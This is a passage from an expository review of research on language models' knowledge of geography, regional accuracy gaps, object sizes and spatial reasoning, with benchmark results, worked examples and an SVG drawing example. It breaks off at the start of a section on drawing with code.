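Researchers can ask a model for the coordinates of a named place and measure the error in kilometres. In *GPT4GEO*, Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 this way soon after its release. GPT-4 also accepts images, so it may not be a text-only model. Across 160 settlements, its answers were less accurate for those with smaller populations, and the worst was 4,000 km off. When the researchers gave coordinates and asked for the settlement's name, most answers were wrong.

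They also asked GPT-4 for the distances between pairs of cities. For North American pairs, the average error was 51 per cent for towns of under 20,000 people and 13 per cent for cities of over 500,000. For African pairs, the corresponding errors were 33 and 18 per cent. As a baseline, shuffling the correct distances among one set of European pairs gave an error of 152 per cent, so GPT-4's answers clearly contained some information about distance.

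GPT-4 did best on facts that appear in published lists. The heights it gave for the 300 tallest mountains were off by 0.07 per cent on average. Given only the coordinates of points along three lines through the Alps and northern Italy, it produced elevations that roughly followed the terrain but were not accurate. Roberts and colleagues suggest that errors grow when the model may not have seen the answer in training and has to interpolate.

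Country outlines were the least reliable. GPT-4 had to list about 50 points clockwise around a border or coast. The outlines were usually near the right location and resembled the real shape, but the points often criss-crossed, and the outline of Africa was consistently wrong. The outline of Australia improved after several rounds of feedback, though some of that improvement came from the person giving the feedback.

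Decoupes and Guille provide better evidence about text-only models. In 2026 they asked 29 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in mainland France. They redrew the country's outline by joining the predicted positions of border towns. The best model, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, had a mean error of 87 km. France is roughly 1,000 km across, so the outline from this model's predictions was recognisable.

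The outline from the older Mistral-7B was badly distorted, mainly because the model had trouble with negative numbers. Places west of Greenwich have negative longitudes, and several Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign. Without it, Brest moves from about 4.5° west to 4.5° east, some 660 km away and roughly as far east as Lyon. A large error in kilometres can therefore come from one missing character, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned the wrong location for Brittany.

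Compressing the models to save memory, by storing their parameters less precisely, also made their answers much worse. Decoupes and Guille recommend a smaller model at full precision over a larger compressed one. They excluded the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which they could run only in compressed form, because too many of the answers were unusable.

For a famous place, the error can be a few hundred metres. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) describes a test in which models were asked repeatedly for the coordinates of one landmark in Innsbruck. GPT-4o's typical error was 268 m. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly the same answer each time, about 316 m too far north, so it seems to have recalled a slightly wrong figure. Both models were also trained on images, and results for a single landmark are weak evidence about places in general.

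*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 17 tasks, using a database of cities with more than 15,000 people. The Qwen3 models, and apparently the two Mistral models, are text-only, while the GPT, Gemini and Claude models are not. Given a pair of coordinates, the models named the right country 59 to 97 per cent of the time but the right city only 1 to 23 per cent.

The city scores understate the models' accuracy. One correct answer is Canidelo, a suburb about 5 km from the centre of Porto, so a model that answered "Porto" would be marked wrong. Truong and colleagues found that models often named a prominent city in the right country or region.

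Calculating distances is a separate skill from knowing where places are. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 per cent on distances when the question supplied both pairs of coordinates, but it did worse than several weaker models on tasks that require knowledge of real places. Truong and colleagues also found that the models' answers held up after they added noise to the coordinates, which they take as a sign of real understanding rather than memorisation. This is good evidence against exact look-up, but it doesn't rule out the coarse interpolation behind the land-and-water blobs, which would also tolerate small changes.

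### Lower accuracy about some regions

Researchers use "regional bias" for at least three problems. A model may answer questions about a region less accurately, rate its people unfavourably, or mention it too often when the question has nothing to do with places. Each can occur without the others. For example, a model could give the coordinates of every town in Chad correctly and still rate Chadians as less intelligent than Swedes.

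On tasks that Truong and colleagues designed to require knowledge of places, models scored 75.8 per cent for North America and 59.6 per cent for East Asia. Given a city's coordinates, they named the right city 14.7 per cent of the time in North America, 3.8 per cent in East Asia and 2.6 per cent in South Asia. Some of this gap may come from the test, since it is harder to pick the right town where many large towns are close together. On three tasks that need only calculation, scores differed by less than 9 points between regions.

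WorldBench, a 2024 test by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, avoids the problem of crowded towns by asking for national statistics, such as population or carbon dioxide emissions. Truong and colleagues report that the error rate was 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, and *BRoverbs* (2025) reports that errors were also higher for lower-income countries. Roberts and colleagues had asked GPT-4 similar questions and found no consistent difference between continents, although its population figures were less accurate for small countries.

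Models' accuracy on news events follows a similar pattern. *TiEBe* (2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions over ten years. Models did better on countries with higher incomes, more schooling and higher Human Development Index scores. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

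*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026) asked 34 models for complete lists of three to ten facts, such as the nominees for an award. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 per cent, and text-only DeepSeek V3.1 scored 29.3. Models of all families and sizes did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about the Americas and Europe. Giving nine of the models the relevant Wikipedia page raised their overall scores by 34 to 65 points, so most errors came from missing knowledge.

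The regional ranking in *ListQA* is less certain than the overall scores because North America accounts for 78 per cent of the 9,045 questions. People also wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables they chose themselves, so the African questions may simply have been harder.

These differences persist in larger models. Godey and colleagues found that accuracy improved with model size on every continent but became more unequal between countries. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when a few countries account for nearly all of the total error.

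The coefficient can rise even when the error falls in every country. Suppose the average squared error falls from 50 to 10 in one country and from 100 to 40 in another. The gap narrows from 50 to 30, but the second country's error is now four times the first's instead of twice, so the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The result therefore means that larger models reduced errors by a greater proportion for well-covered countries, not that they became worse for the others.

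### Unfavourable ratings and unprompted mentions

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), by Rohin Manvi and colleagues, covers opinions as well as facts. The researchers asked models to rate places on subjective topics, including how likeable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working their people are. These questions have no correct answers, so differences between regions cannot be simple factual errors. Truong and colleagues summarise the finding as a systematic bias against poorer regions. The ratings also matched the models' answers to more realistic requests, so the rating format alone does not explain them.

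How readily a model picks one region over another is harder to measure. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests, run between July and September 2024, in which ten models each answered 100 questions that gave no grounds for a choice. One question asked whether Spain or India would win a football final if the teams were equally talented. Each model's score is the share of questions on which it chose a side, multiplied by ten. GPT-3.5 scored 9.5, text-only Mistral 7B 2.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5.

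This score doesn't measure preference for any region. A model that picked Spain half the time and India the other half would get the maximum score of 10 without favouring either. Many of the questions also required a one-word answer, which makes it awkward to reply that there is not enough information. The scores mostly reflect how readily each model follows that instruction.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, recorded which countries three small text models (GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM) mention. For each country, they also found the units in a model that responded most strongly to news sentences naming it, then linked countries whose units overlapped. For English-language news, about half of the countries were linked to their real neighbours or to neighbours of those neighbours. The links were less accurate when the researchers translated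 the same news into other languages, so the models' geographic knowledge was less available in those languages.

Researchers had the models continue phrases such as "However, in Spain" and traced the people, places and organisations in the text to their countries. About 11.5 per cent came from the United States, some 28 times the share it would have had if all 246 countries and territories that appeared were equally represented. The researchers compared the generated text with news, which also concentrates on powerful countries. In every language they tested, the ten most mentioned countries took up a larger share of the generated text than of the news, which suggests that the models exaggerated an imbalance already present in human writing.

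A chatbot may also mention a place because the company running it has added the user's location to the prompt. Col and Chan (2026) measured this in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, using requests unrelated to location. When Qwen3-8B was told that the user was in Kiribati and asked for a metaphor about time, it wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati. Text-only Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the user's country in up to 31.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.04 per cent when the prompt gave no location.

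The regional pattern differed from the one for accuracy. Models were most likely to bring up the user's country when it was in Oceania and generally least likely when it was in Asia, and the rate had no significant relation to national income. Col and Chan's measure counts mentions of one country at a time, so a model that often brought up the United States would still score low on average across 193 countries. The figure of 0.04 per cent therefore does not show that models are neutral by default.

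### Whether the amount of text explains the gaps

The usual explanation for lower accuracy in some regions is that less training text covers them. Godey and colleagues tested this with the Pythia models because their training corpus is public. They counted how often each country's name appears in a sample of 3.5 million documents from the corpus and compared the counts with the probe errors. Places in frequently named countries tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not significant. They did not count place names within countries because many are ambiguous. For example, "Fully" is also the name of a town in Switzerland.

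*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall increases with model size and topic frequency. GPT-4's errors were larger for small towns, which people write about less. Regional gaps were much smaller on tasks that need only calculation.

The amount of text is only part of the explanation. Godey and colleagues found that XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, encoded geography less accurately than comparable models, although its training text probably covered more of the world. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) measured how well OPT and BLOOM predict English tweets from the areas around 927 airports. The models predicted tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom best and those from South and Southeast Asia worst. Yet BLOOM predicted English tweets from Mongolia better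 than those from Australia, which must produce far more English text. Income and other social factors did not fully explain the pattern either. This test measures familiarity with how people write as well as knowledge of their surroundings, so it is only indirect evidence about geography.

Different tests also disagree about which regions do badly:

| Test | Strongest regions | Weakest regions |
|---|---|---|
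| Naming a city from its coordinates (Truong and colleagues) | North America, Western Europe | South Asia, East Asia |
| Recalling lists of facts (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran) | South America, North America, Europe | Africa, Asia |
| Decoding coordinates from Pythia-1B (Godey and colleagues) | North America, Europe | Oceania, South Asia, South America |
| Predicting local tweets in English (Dunn and colleagues) | United States, United Kingdom | South and Southeast Asia |

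Results for South Asia, or Asia as a whole, are weak in all four tests. South America is among the best in one test and the worst in another. The probe may be partly responsible, because a regularised linear probe tends to pull its predictions towards the average position. Places near the edge of the coordinate range, such as Chile or New Zealand, would have large errors even if the model encoded their locations accurately.

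The language of the test may matter too. A model's information about a Chinese town might be tied mainly to the town's name in Chinese characters, but most of these tests are in English. Decoupes and Guille found that probes usually located French towns best when the prompt asking for their coordinates was in French. None of these studies trained the same model several times with different amounts of text about one region, which would be the most direct way to test the effect of training text.

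### Describing places the model was not taught

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, controls what its models learn about two cities. The researchers took descriptions of location from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "three blocks from the nearest beach", and trained models to generate such descriptions when given a position. They divided each city into squares, about 550 m across in Los Angeles and over a kilometre across in London, and withheld every listing in a fifth of the squares.

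The models received positions in several forms, including coordinates written as text and a continuous encoding, which is a list of 144 numbers passed to the model in place of a token. Nearby places have similar values in this encoding. The table gives results for text-only GPT-OSS in Los Angeles. The score measures how similar in meaning the model's descriptions are to the real ones. For comparison, descriptions picked at random from the training listings scored 0.441 at taught places.

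| How the model receives the position | Taught places | Withheld areas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the grid square | 0.513 | 0.492 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| No model: copy from the four nearest taught places | – | 0.521 |

With text coordinates, the model did well on places it had been taught, but its advantage over random descriptions shrank by about a fifth in the withheld areas. With the continuous encoding, it kept almost all of that advantage. The researchers conclude that text coordinates work well as labels for stored facts, while the encoding helps a model connect those facts across space. Nearby places can have text coordinates that look very different. For example, the latitudes 33.999 and 34.001 share few digits but are only about 220 m apart.

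The contrast is real but modest. Even with text coordinates, GPT-OSS described the withheld areas slightly better than copying from the nearest listings did, so it had learned more than a list of separate facts. In Los Angeles, the encoding's advantage over text was also smaller for the two models that had learned from images (0.009 for Qwen3.5 and 0.003 for Gemma 4) than for GPT-OSS (0.020). But the encoding held up better than copying farther from the nearest taught place, and it gave the best results in the most distant fifth of test locations in five of the six combinations of model and city.

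The encoding already contains the city's layout, because its designers built it to preserve distance. The experiment therefore shows that a text-only model can use a continuous map when given one, but not whether ordinary training text produces such a map. Only the results from before the extra training address that question. At that stage, GPT-OSS scored 0.405 in Los Angeles, below the score for random descriptions. The researchers infer that the original models knew little about either city. However, the random descriptions came from real listings and shared their style, so GPT-OSS's low score may partly reflect its writing style rather than a lack of knowledge.

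## Relative size and described physical situations

Researchers have found information about relative size in simple word statistics, even though reporting bias should make it harder to learn from text than geography. Published tables give the latitude of thousands of towns, but hardly any text states that a horse is larger than a mouse. Researchers have also tested whether models can infer sizes and positions that hold only in the situation a text describes.

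### A size scale in word vectors

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, looked for size in the static embedding GloVe. Their method, semantic projection, draws a straight line from the word "small" to the word "large" and checks where the names of animals fall along it. If v(word) is a word's list of numbers, then

size direction s = v(large) − v(small)

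size score of an animal = v(animal) · s,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

In an invented example with two numbers per word, if "small" is (2, 1) and "large" is (5, 2), the size direction is (3, 1).

| Animal | Numbers | Calculation | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (4, 1) | 3×4 + 1×1 | 13 |
| Tiger | (2, 6) | 3×2 + 1×6 | 12 |
| Mouse | (1, 2) | 3×1 + 1×2 | 5 |

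In this example, the horse and the tiger are the farthest apart (5.4, compared with 4.1 for tiger and mouse and 3.2 for horse and mouse). That is plausible for real embeddings too, because people write about farm animals and predators in different contexts. On the size scale, however, the horse and the tiger are next to each other, and all three pairs are in the order most people would give.

In the real test, Grand and colleagues averaged the nine lines joining each of "small", "little" and "tiny" to each of "large", "big" and "huge". They compared the scores with ratings from 25 people for each combination of category and property. The table gives some of their 52 results. The last column is the percentage of pairs that are in the same order in the scores and the ratings. Guessing would give 50.

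| Category and property | Correlation with ratings | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, size | 0.67 | 74 |
| Mythological creatures, size | 0.70 | 76 |
| US states, size | 0.35 | 58 |
| World cities, size | 0.14 | 56 |
| Animals, danger | 0.60 | 70 |
| Animals, speed | 0.36 | 62 |
| Animals, weight | 0.07 | 51 |
| Median of all 52 | 0.47 | 65 |

The researchers choose only the words at the two ends of the line and don't fit the method to examples of large and small animals. It is therefore stronger evidence than a linear probe that the order is already present in the embedding. Both ends are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, such as the "large" words, the median correlation fell to 0.06.

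A few extreme cases, such as whales and mice, could produce a high correlation even if the scale failed for everything in between. To check this, the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 combinations with significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the scale also works for ordinary cases, though less well. People also agreed with one another slightly less about the remaining items.

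The result for weight is the most puzzling, because large animals are generally heavy. If the embedding held anything like a physical description of each animal, it should order animals by weight about as well as by size. The low score for weight may arise because "heavy" and "light" have many unrelated uses, as in "heavy traffic" and "light blue", so the line between their vectors may not follow weight. A fitted probe might still find weight elsewhere in the same vectors. Semantic projection shows that word statistics contain some knowledge of size, but a low score does not show that knowledge is absent.

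### Clues to size in verbs

The order along the line must come from the text. Some of it may come from direct descriptions, such as "a tiny mouse", but verbs also carry information about size. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, point out that "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler, although nobody would bother to say so. Similarly, "x threw y" usually implies that x is larger and heavier than y, and that y ends up moving faster.

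Forbes and Choi built a program that infers facts about verbs and objects together. If it finds many sentences in which a person throws a basketball, it links the questions "Is a person larger than a basketball?" and "Is the thrower usually larger than the thing thrown?" and favours the same answer to both. Evidence about basketballs can then help it infer what "throw" implies about size, which helps it compare people with other objects they throw. It also uses GloVe vectors to link similar objects and similar verbs.

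The researchers collected 3,656 pairs of objects and 813 sentence patterns based on 100 verbs, and asked crowdworkers which object in each pair or pattern was larger, heavier and so on. The program received the answers for 5 per cent of the object pairs and had to predict others, with "about the same" as a third possible answer. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Method | Size | Weight | Speed |
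|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 51 | 55 | 50 |
| Word vectors alone | 71 | 67 | 63 |
| Verbs added, answers for 5% of patterns | 68 | 70 | 60 |
| Verbs added, answers for 20% of patterns | 75 | 76 | 61 |

The last row supports the idea that the verbs people use reveal sizes they do not state. But the program beat word vectors on size only when it also received more human answers about verbs, so part of the gain may come from those extra answers. Verbs helped most with weight and did not help with speed.

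Verbs can also mislead. A driver stops a car with a brake, but the brake pedal is much lighter than the car. Writers use physical verbs figuratively too, as when a government contains a revolution. The program counted patterns in a huge collection of text without analyzing the sentences around them, so it had to handle such uses.

### When a description reverses the usual sizes

A model that has learned the typical sizes of objects can answer most questions about size without using the situation described. Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023), in *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, described situations in which the usual answer is wrong, to distinguish knowledge of typical sizes from reasoning about the situation. If a house is inside a light bulb, for example, the bulb must be larger than the house.

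One dataset contains 1,112 examples, made by filling 139 sentence templates with different nouns. "A key box contains a key" fits common sense about size, while "a key box contains a monitor" contradicts it. After each sentence, the model had to identify the bigger object in that situation. The test also included questions about sizes in general, without a described situation. All the models in the table are text-only.

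| | No situation (%) | Ordinary situation (%) | Reversed situation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 64 | 69 | 41 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 70 | 72 | 35 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 76 | 86 | 42 |
| People | 79 | 81 | 80 |

Recalling typical sizes and reasoning from the description give the same answer in ordinary situations, so GPT-3 could have scored 86 per cent by doing either. In reversed situations they give opposite answers. A model that only recalled typical sizes would be wrong on reversed examples whenever its recall was accurate. If it recalled correctly 76 per cent of the time, it would score about 24 per cent on them, assuming that both sets contain equally familiar objects. A model that reasoned only from the description would score the same on both sets.

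GPT-3's 42 per cent is between these two extremes but below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so typical sizes often overrode the description. ALBERT's scores of 72 and 35 per cent are close to what pure recall would produce. GPT-3 did better when the sentence contained "in" or "into", scoring 94 per cent on ordinary examples and 57 per cent on reversed ones. Without these prepositions, when the clue was usually a verb, it scored 79 and 30 per cent.

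The 79 per cent is hardly better than GPT-3's score with no situation at all, so GPT-3 inferred little about size from verbs alone. Forbes and Choi had extracted such information from word statistics six years earlier. Text can therefore contain information that a model doesn't apply when it processes a particular sentence.

People also got about a fifth of the examples wrong, partly because the program that filled the templates produced some odd sentences, such as "a refrigerator fills a bin". GPT-3's errors on such sentences may reflect reasonable doubt about their meaning. However, people did almost equally well on ordinary and reversed examples, so odd sentences alone don't explain GPT-3's 44-point drop. This version of GPT-3 dates from 2022, so the result is more useful as an example of how to test for recall than as evidence of what current models can do.

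### From household tips to minimal pairs

PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published in 2020, tests practical knowledge of physical situations. Each question gives a household goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle, and two proposed methods that often differ by only a few words. The model has to choose the one that works. However, the model's training text may include the same tip from a do-it-yourself website.

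TRIP, published by Shane Storks and colleagues in 2021, tests whether a model can justify its choice between two short stories, one of which is physically impossible. In the impossible story, someone might break a bowl and later eat soup from it. The model must pick the possible story, identify the two sentences that conflict in the other, and state the physical conditions behind the conflict, such as the bowl being broken. The language models of the time chose the right story much more often than they gave the correct reasons.

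Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, tried to rule out recall through the design of the questions. Each item has two situations and two conclusions:

- Situation 1: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- Situation 2: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- Conclusion 1: The piano is right of Ali.
- Conclusion 2: The piano is left of Ali.

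Conclusion 1 fits only situation 1, and conclusion 2 fits only situation 2. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each conclusion after each situation. The model gets half a point if conclusion 1 is more probable after situation 1 than after situation 2, and another half if conclusion 2 is more probable after situation 2 than after situation 1. A general preference for the word "right" doesn't help, because each conclusion is correct after one situation and wrong after the other. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

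EWoK has 4,374 items in eleven areas. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 text-only models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 70B. The table gives results for the areas most relevant here and the area where the models did best.

| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Physical relations, such as relative size | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Physical interactions, such as dropping or lifting | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
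| Physical dynamics, such as rolling or sliding | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Social interactions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The models did worst on spatial relations, which people found easy. They did much better on social interactions, perhaps because people write more about politeness and help than about which object is to the left of another. Differences in sentence length and word frequency explained only part of the variation between areas.

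Ivanova and colleagues also tried adding up static word vectors for each situation and conclusion, then choosing the closest match. This baseline scored 0.39 overall, which is below chance, probably partly because a sum of word vectors ignores word order. It can't distinguish "the cup is left of the plate" from "the plate is left of the cup". Static embeddings explain much of what a probe finds about countries, but they are of little use when the answer depends on how objects are arranged. The language models still tended to do better on the items that suited the baseline, which suggests that word association influenced their scores.

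People made mistakes too. Many accepted that a bakery to the north of Chao is to the south after Chao turns around. They seem to have applied a rule that works for "in front" and "behind" but not for compass directions, which don't depend on which way a person faces.

The method of testing also affected the results. When Ivanova and colleagues asked the models to rate each combination from 1 to 5, many gave the same number every time. If equal ratings earned no credit, even Llama 3 70B scored only 59 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when its score was based on probabilities. A model can therefore contain knowledge that its answers do not show.

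### Scenes put into words

EWoK's situations are only a sentence or two long. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced SiT-Bench, a benchmark that describes whole scenes in text, with distances in metres and angles in degrees. Its 3,892 questions cover 17 kinds of task, including finding a way through a street, imagining a room from someone else's position and predicting whether a robot's grip will hold.

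The scenes began as images of places such as homes, streets and robot workstations. Models that accept images wrote many of the descriptions, and the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 removed questions that were trivial or could not be answered from the text. Human experts then reviewed the remaining questions. The tested models received only the text.

This allows a comparison between text-only models and similar models that also learned from images. The table gives overall accuracy when models answered directly and when they first wrote out their reasoning.

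| Model | Training | Direct (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Text only | 34.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Text and images | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text only | 37.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text and images | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Text only | 37.1 | 43.7 |

Random guessing would score 27.3 per cent, and people scored 74.4 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was trained on images as well as text, scored 59.5 per cent.

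Image-trained models did better than their text-only counterparts, even though this test contained no images. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on millions of images improves a language model's understanding of spatial language. But as in the training experiments above, some of the advantage may come from captions and other additional training.

The advantage also shrank when the models could reason in writing before answering, from 4.2 points to 0.6 for the 8-billion-parameter models and from 4.0 to 1.4 for the smaller pair. This suggests that image training made some spatial steps quicker, and that a text-only model could take the same steps in writing. If images had supplied knowledge that text lacks, written reasoning should not have closed most of the gap.

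The effect of reasoning varied greatly between tasks. These are some results for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest text-only model in the comparison:

| Task | Direct (%) | With reasoning (%) | People (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring movement from successive views | 60.6 | 85.8 | 83.0 | 50 |
| Checking objects for consistency across views | 21.5 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 25 |
| Taking another observer's perspective | 33.1 | 47.3 | 71.2 | 25 |
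| Tracking fine details of a scene | 39.3 | 55.1 | 72.1 | 25 |
| Rotating a shape mentally | 36.0 | 37.0 | 68.0 | 25 |
| How a hand and an object interact | 29.5 | 13.3 | 71.5 | 25 |

With reasoning, a text-only model matched people at inferring movement and came close at keeping track of objects across views, but it made no real progress on mental rotation. Its score for hands and objects was well below the 25 per cent expected by chance, so it was consistently choosing a wrong option. It may have interpreted the descriptions differently from the people who wrote the answer key, since a lack of physical knowledge would more likely produce a score near chance.

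All the models did very poorly at turning a description into a map of the whole scene. Gemini scored 8.3 per cent and DeepSeek at most 3.3. People scored only 26.8 per cent, and the scoring requires output in a fixed format, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the task itself.

### Recent scores on everyday questions

SimpleBench was the best-known test on which ordinary people outperformed leading models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes it as 213 written questions about space, time and social situations, with six options each. Some are trick questions. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question.

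SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human average of 83.7 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro later led with 76.4 per cent. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Anthropic's Claude Fable took first place in June 2026 with 81.9 per cent.

The models have since passed the human average. The website Tabbit lists 86.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5 for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

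The human average is too imprecise to show exactly when models overtook people. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way, before allowing for differences between the nine people. Claude Fable's 81.9 and Fable 5.1's 86.6 are both within that margin of the human average. The scores do establish that models went from about half the human level to roughly equal to it in around two years.

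These leading models were trained on images, so their scores do not show what can be learned from text alone. SiT-Bench provides a better comparison for that, although the models it tested date from 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, some written and some with images. It tested 18 models, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, on groups of four closely related questions. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on a stricter score that requires consistent success across a whole group. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, so relatively few concerned written descriptions.

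Most of these tests are in English. Global PIQA extends PIQA's format to more than 100 languages, with questions written by people who speak them, and reports accuracy gaps of up to 37 points between languages. Objects behave the same way whatever language describes them, so most of such a gap probably reflects how well a model handles the language, though some may reflect the local foods, tools and customs that many of the questions involve. A low score in one language is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the physical knowledge.

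### Three explanations for the remaining errors

A wrong answer about a described scene can have at least three causes. The model may not have learned how the physical world works. It may have learned this but answer wrongly because the wording resembles that of a more familiar question. Or it may have learned each fact but fail to track the scene as it changes.

EWoK's piano can be used to tell these apart. Here are three versions of the question, the second and third invented for this purpose:

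1. The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. Where is the piano?
2. The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns the lamp to the left. Where is the piano?
3. The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left, then left again, then left once more. Where is the piano?

If each turn is a quarter circle, the answers are to Ali's right, still in front, and to Ali's left. In the third version, the piano is on the right after one turn, behind after two and on the left after three. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors:

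| Cause of the errors | One turn | The lamp | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing physical knowledge | Wrong | Probably right | Wrong |
| Misleading wording | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Losing track of the scene | Right | Right | Wrong |

A model that hasn't learned how turning changes left and right will fail the first question, however clearly it is worded. A model misled by wording will answer the second question as if Ali had turned. A model that loses track of where the piano is will fail only the third question, and should improve if it can write down the piano's position after each turn.

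Missing knowledge is the most natural explanation for the EWoK results. The items are short, contain no tricks and don't require long chains of reasoning, yet the average text-only model scored only 0.62 on spatial relations. However, the models couldn't reason in writing, so some may have had the relevant knowledge without being able to apply it in one step. Models from 2024 were also much weaker than current ones.

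For the text-only models in SiT-Bench, losing track explains more of the errors. Written reasoning adds no new facts about the world, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score for consistency across views from 21.5 to 63 per cent. Guo and colleagues found similar tracking in Gemini's written reasoning. In one case, it correctly treated a mixer in the middle of the north view as possibly the same one as on the left of the east view, and so avoided counting it twice. In other cases, it identified the overlap but made an arithmetic error when adding up the objects, which isn't evidence about its grasp of space.

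Mental rotation is the clearest example of a problem that reasoning did not fix. A model might lack a reliable method for rotating shapes, or it might have one that takes so many steps that it makes a mistake. Testing smaller rotations of simpler shapes would help distinguish these explanations, since a model with a sound method should succeed when there are few steps.

Misleading wording matters most on SimpleBench, which deliberately includes trick questions. Epoch AI reports that the standard prompt includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer", which should help models avoid some of the traps. In Kondo and colleagues' reversed examples, a familiar answer also conflicts with the text, but the sentences state the unusual situation openly. GPT-3's errors there therefore show a failure to use the description, not just a failure to notice a trick.

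Among the leading models, missing knowledge is the least likely cause of errors on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models could succeed on every group of related questions at least some of the time. A model that lacked the necessary fact should fail consistently, so these models mostly knew enough but applied it unreliably. This evidence comes from image-trained models. To test whether the same is true of text-only models, researchers could ask a recent one many sets of questions like the three about Ali, several times each, with and without written reasoning.

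## Drawing pictures by writing code

In the tests with written scenes, the model only has to keep track of positions it is given, such as a piano in front of Ali. To draw a picture, a model has to choose the positions itself. A model that outputs only text can draw by writing code that another program turns into an image.

### A house in SVG

These lines of SVG draw a house on a canvas 100 units wide and 100 units high:

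```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect x="25" y="50" width="50" height="40" fill="tan"/>
  <polygon points="20,50 80,50 50,20" fill="brown"/>
  <rect x="45" y="65" width="10" height="25" fill="black"/>
</svg>
```

The three shapes are the wall, the roof and the door. The x values count from the left edge and the y values from the top, so a larger y is lower down. The numbers depend on one another. The roof rests on the wall because both have an edge at y = 50, and the door reaches the ground because its bottom edge (65 + 25) is level with the wall's (50 + 40). The order also matters, because a browser paints later shapes over earlier ones. If the door came first, the wall would hide it.

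A language model writes these numbers one token at a time, usually without seeing the result. It may work out the arrangement from what it has learned about houses, or repeat, with small changes, code that someone posted on the web. A good picture doesn't show which it did. A bad picture is also ambiguous, because the model may have worked out a sensible arrangement but failed to express it in code.

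The first well-known example came in 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and other researchers at Microsoft were testing an early version of GPT-4 and asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in scientific documents. The code produced a recognisable unicorn, which the radio programme This American Life used to illustrate an episode about the tests. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) cites it as a drawing by a model that had never seen an image. This claim is hard to confirm because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data and a later version accepts images. A single picture also can't show whether the model composed the drawing or recalled it from its training data, whatever that data included.

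### Drawing, recognising and correcting

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad set of tests in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 models to draw shapes, common objects and whole scenes in four programming languages, including TikZ. They used the version of GPT-4 without image input, but the same doubt about its training remains. Older open models such as Llama 2 could not reliably write drawing code that ran.

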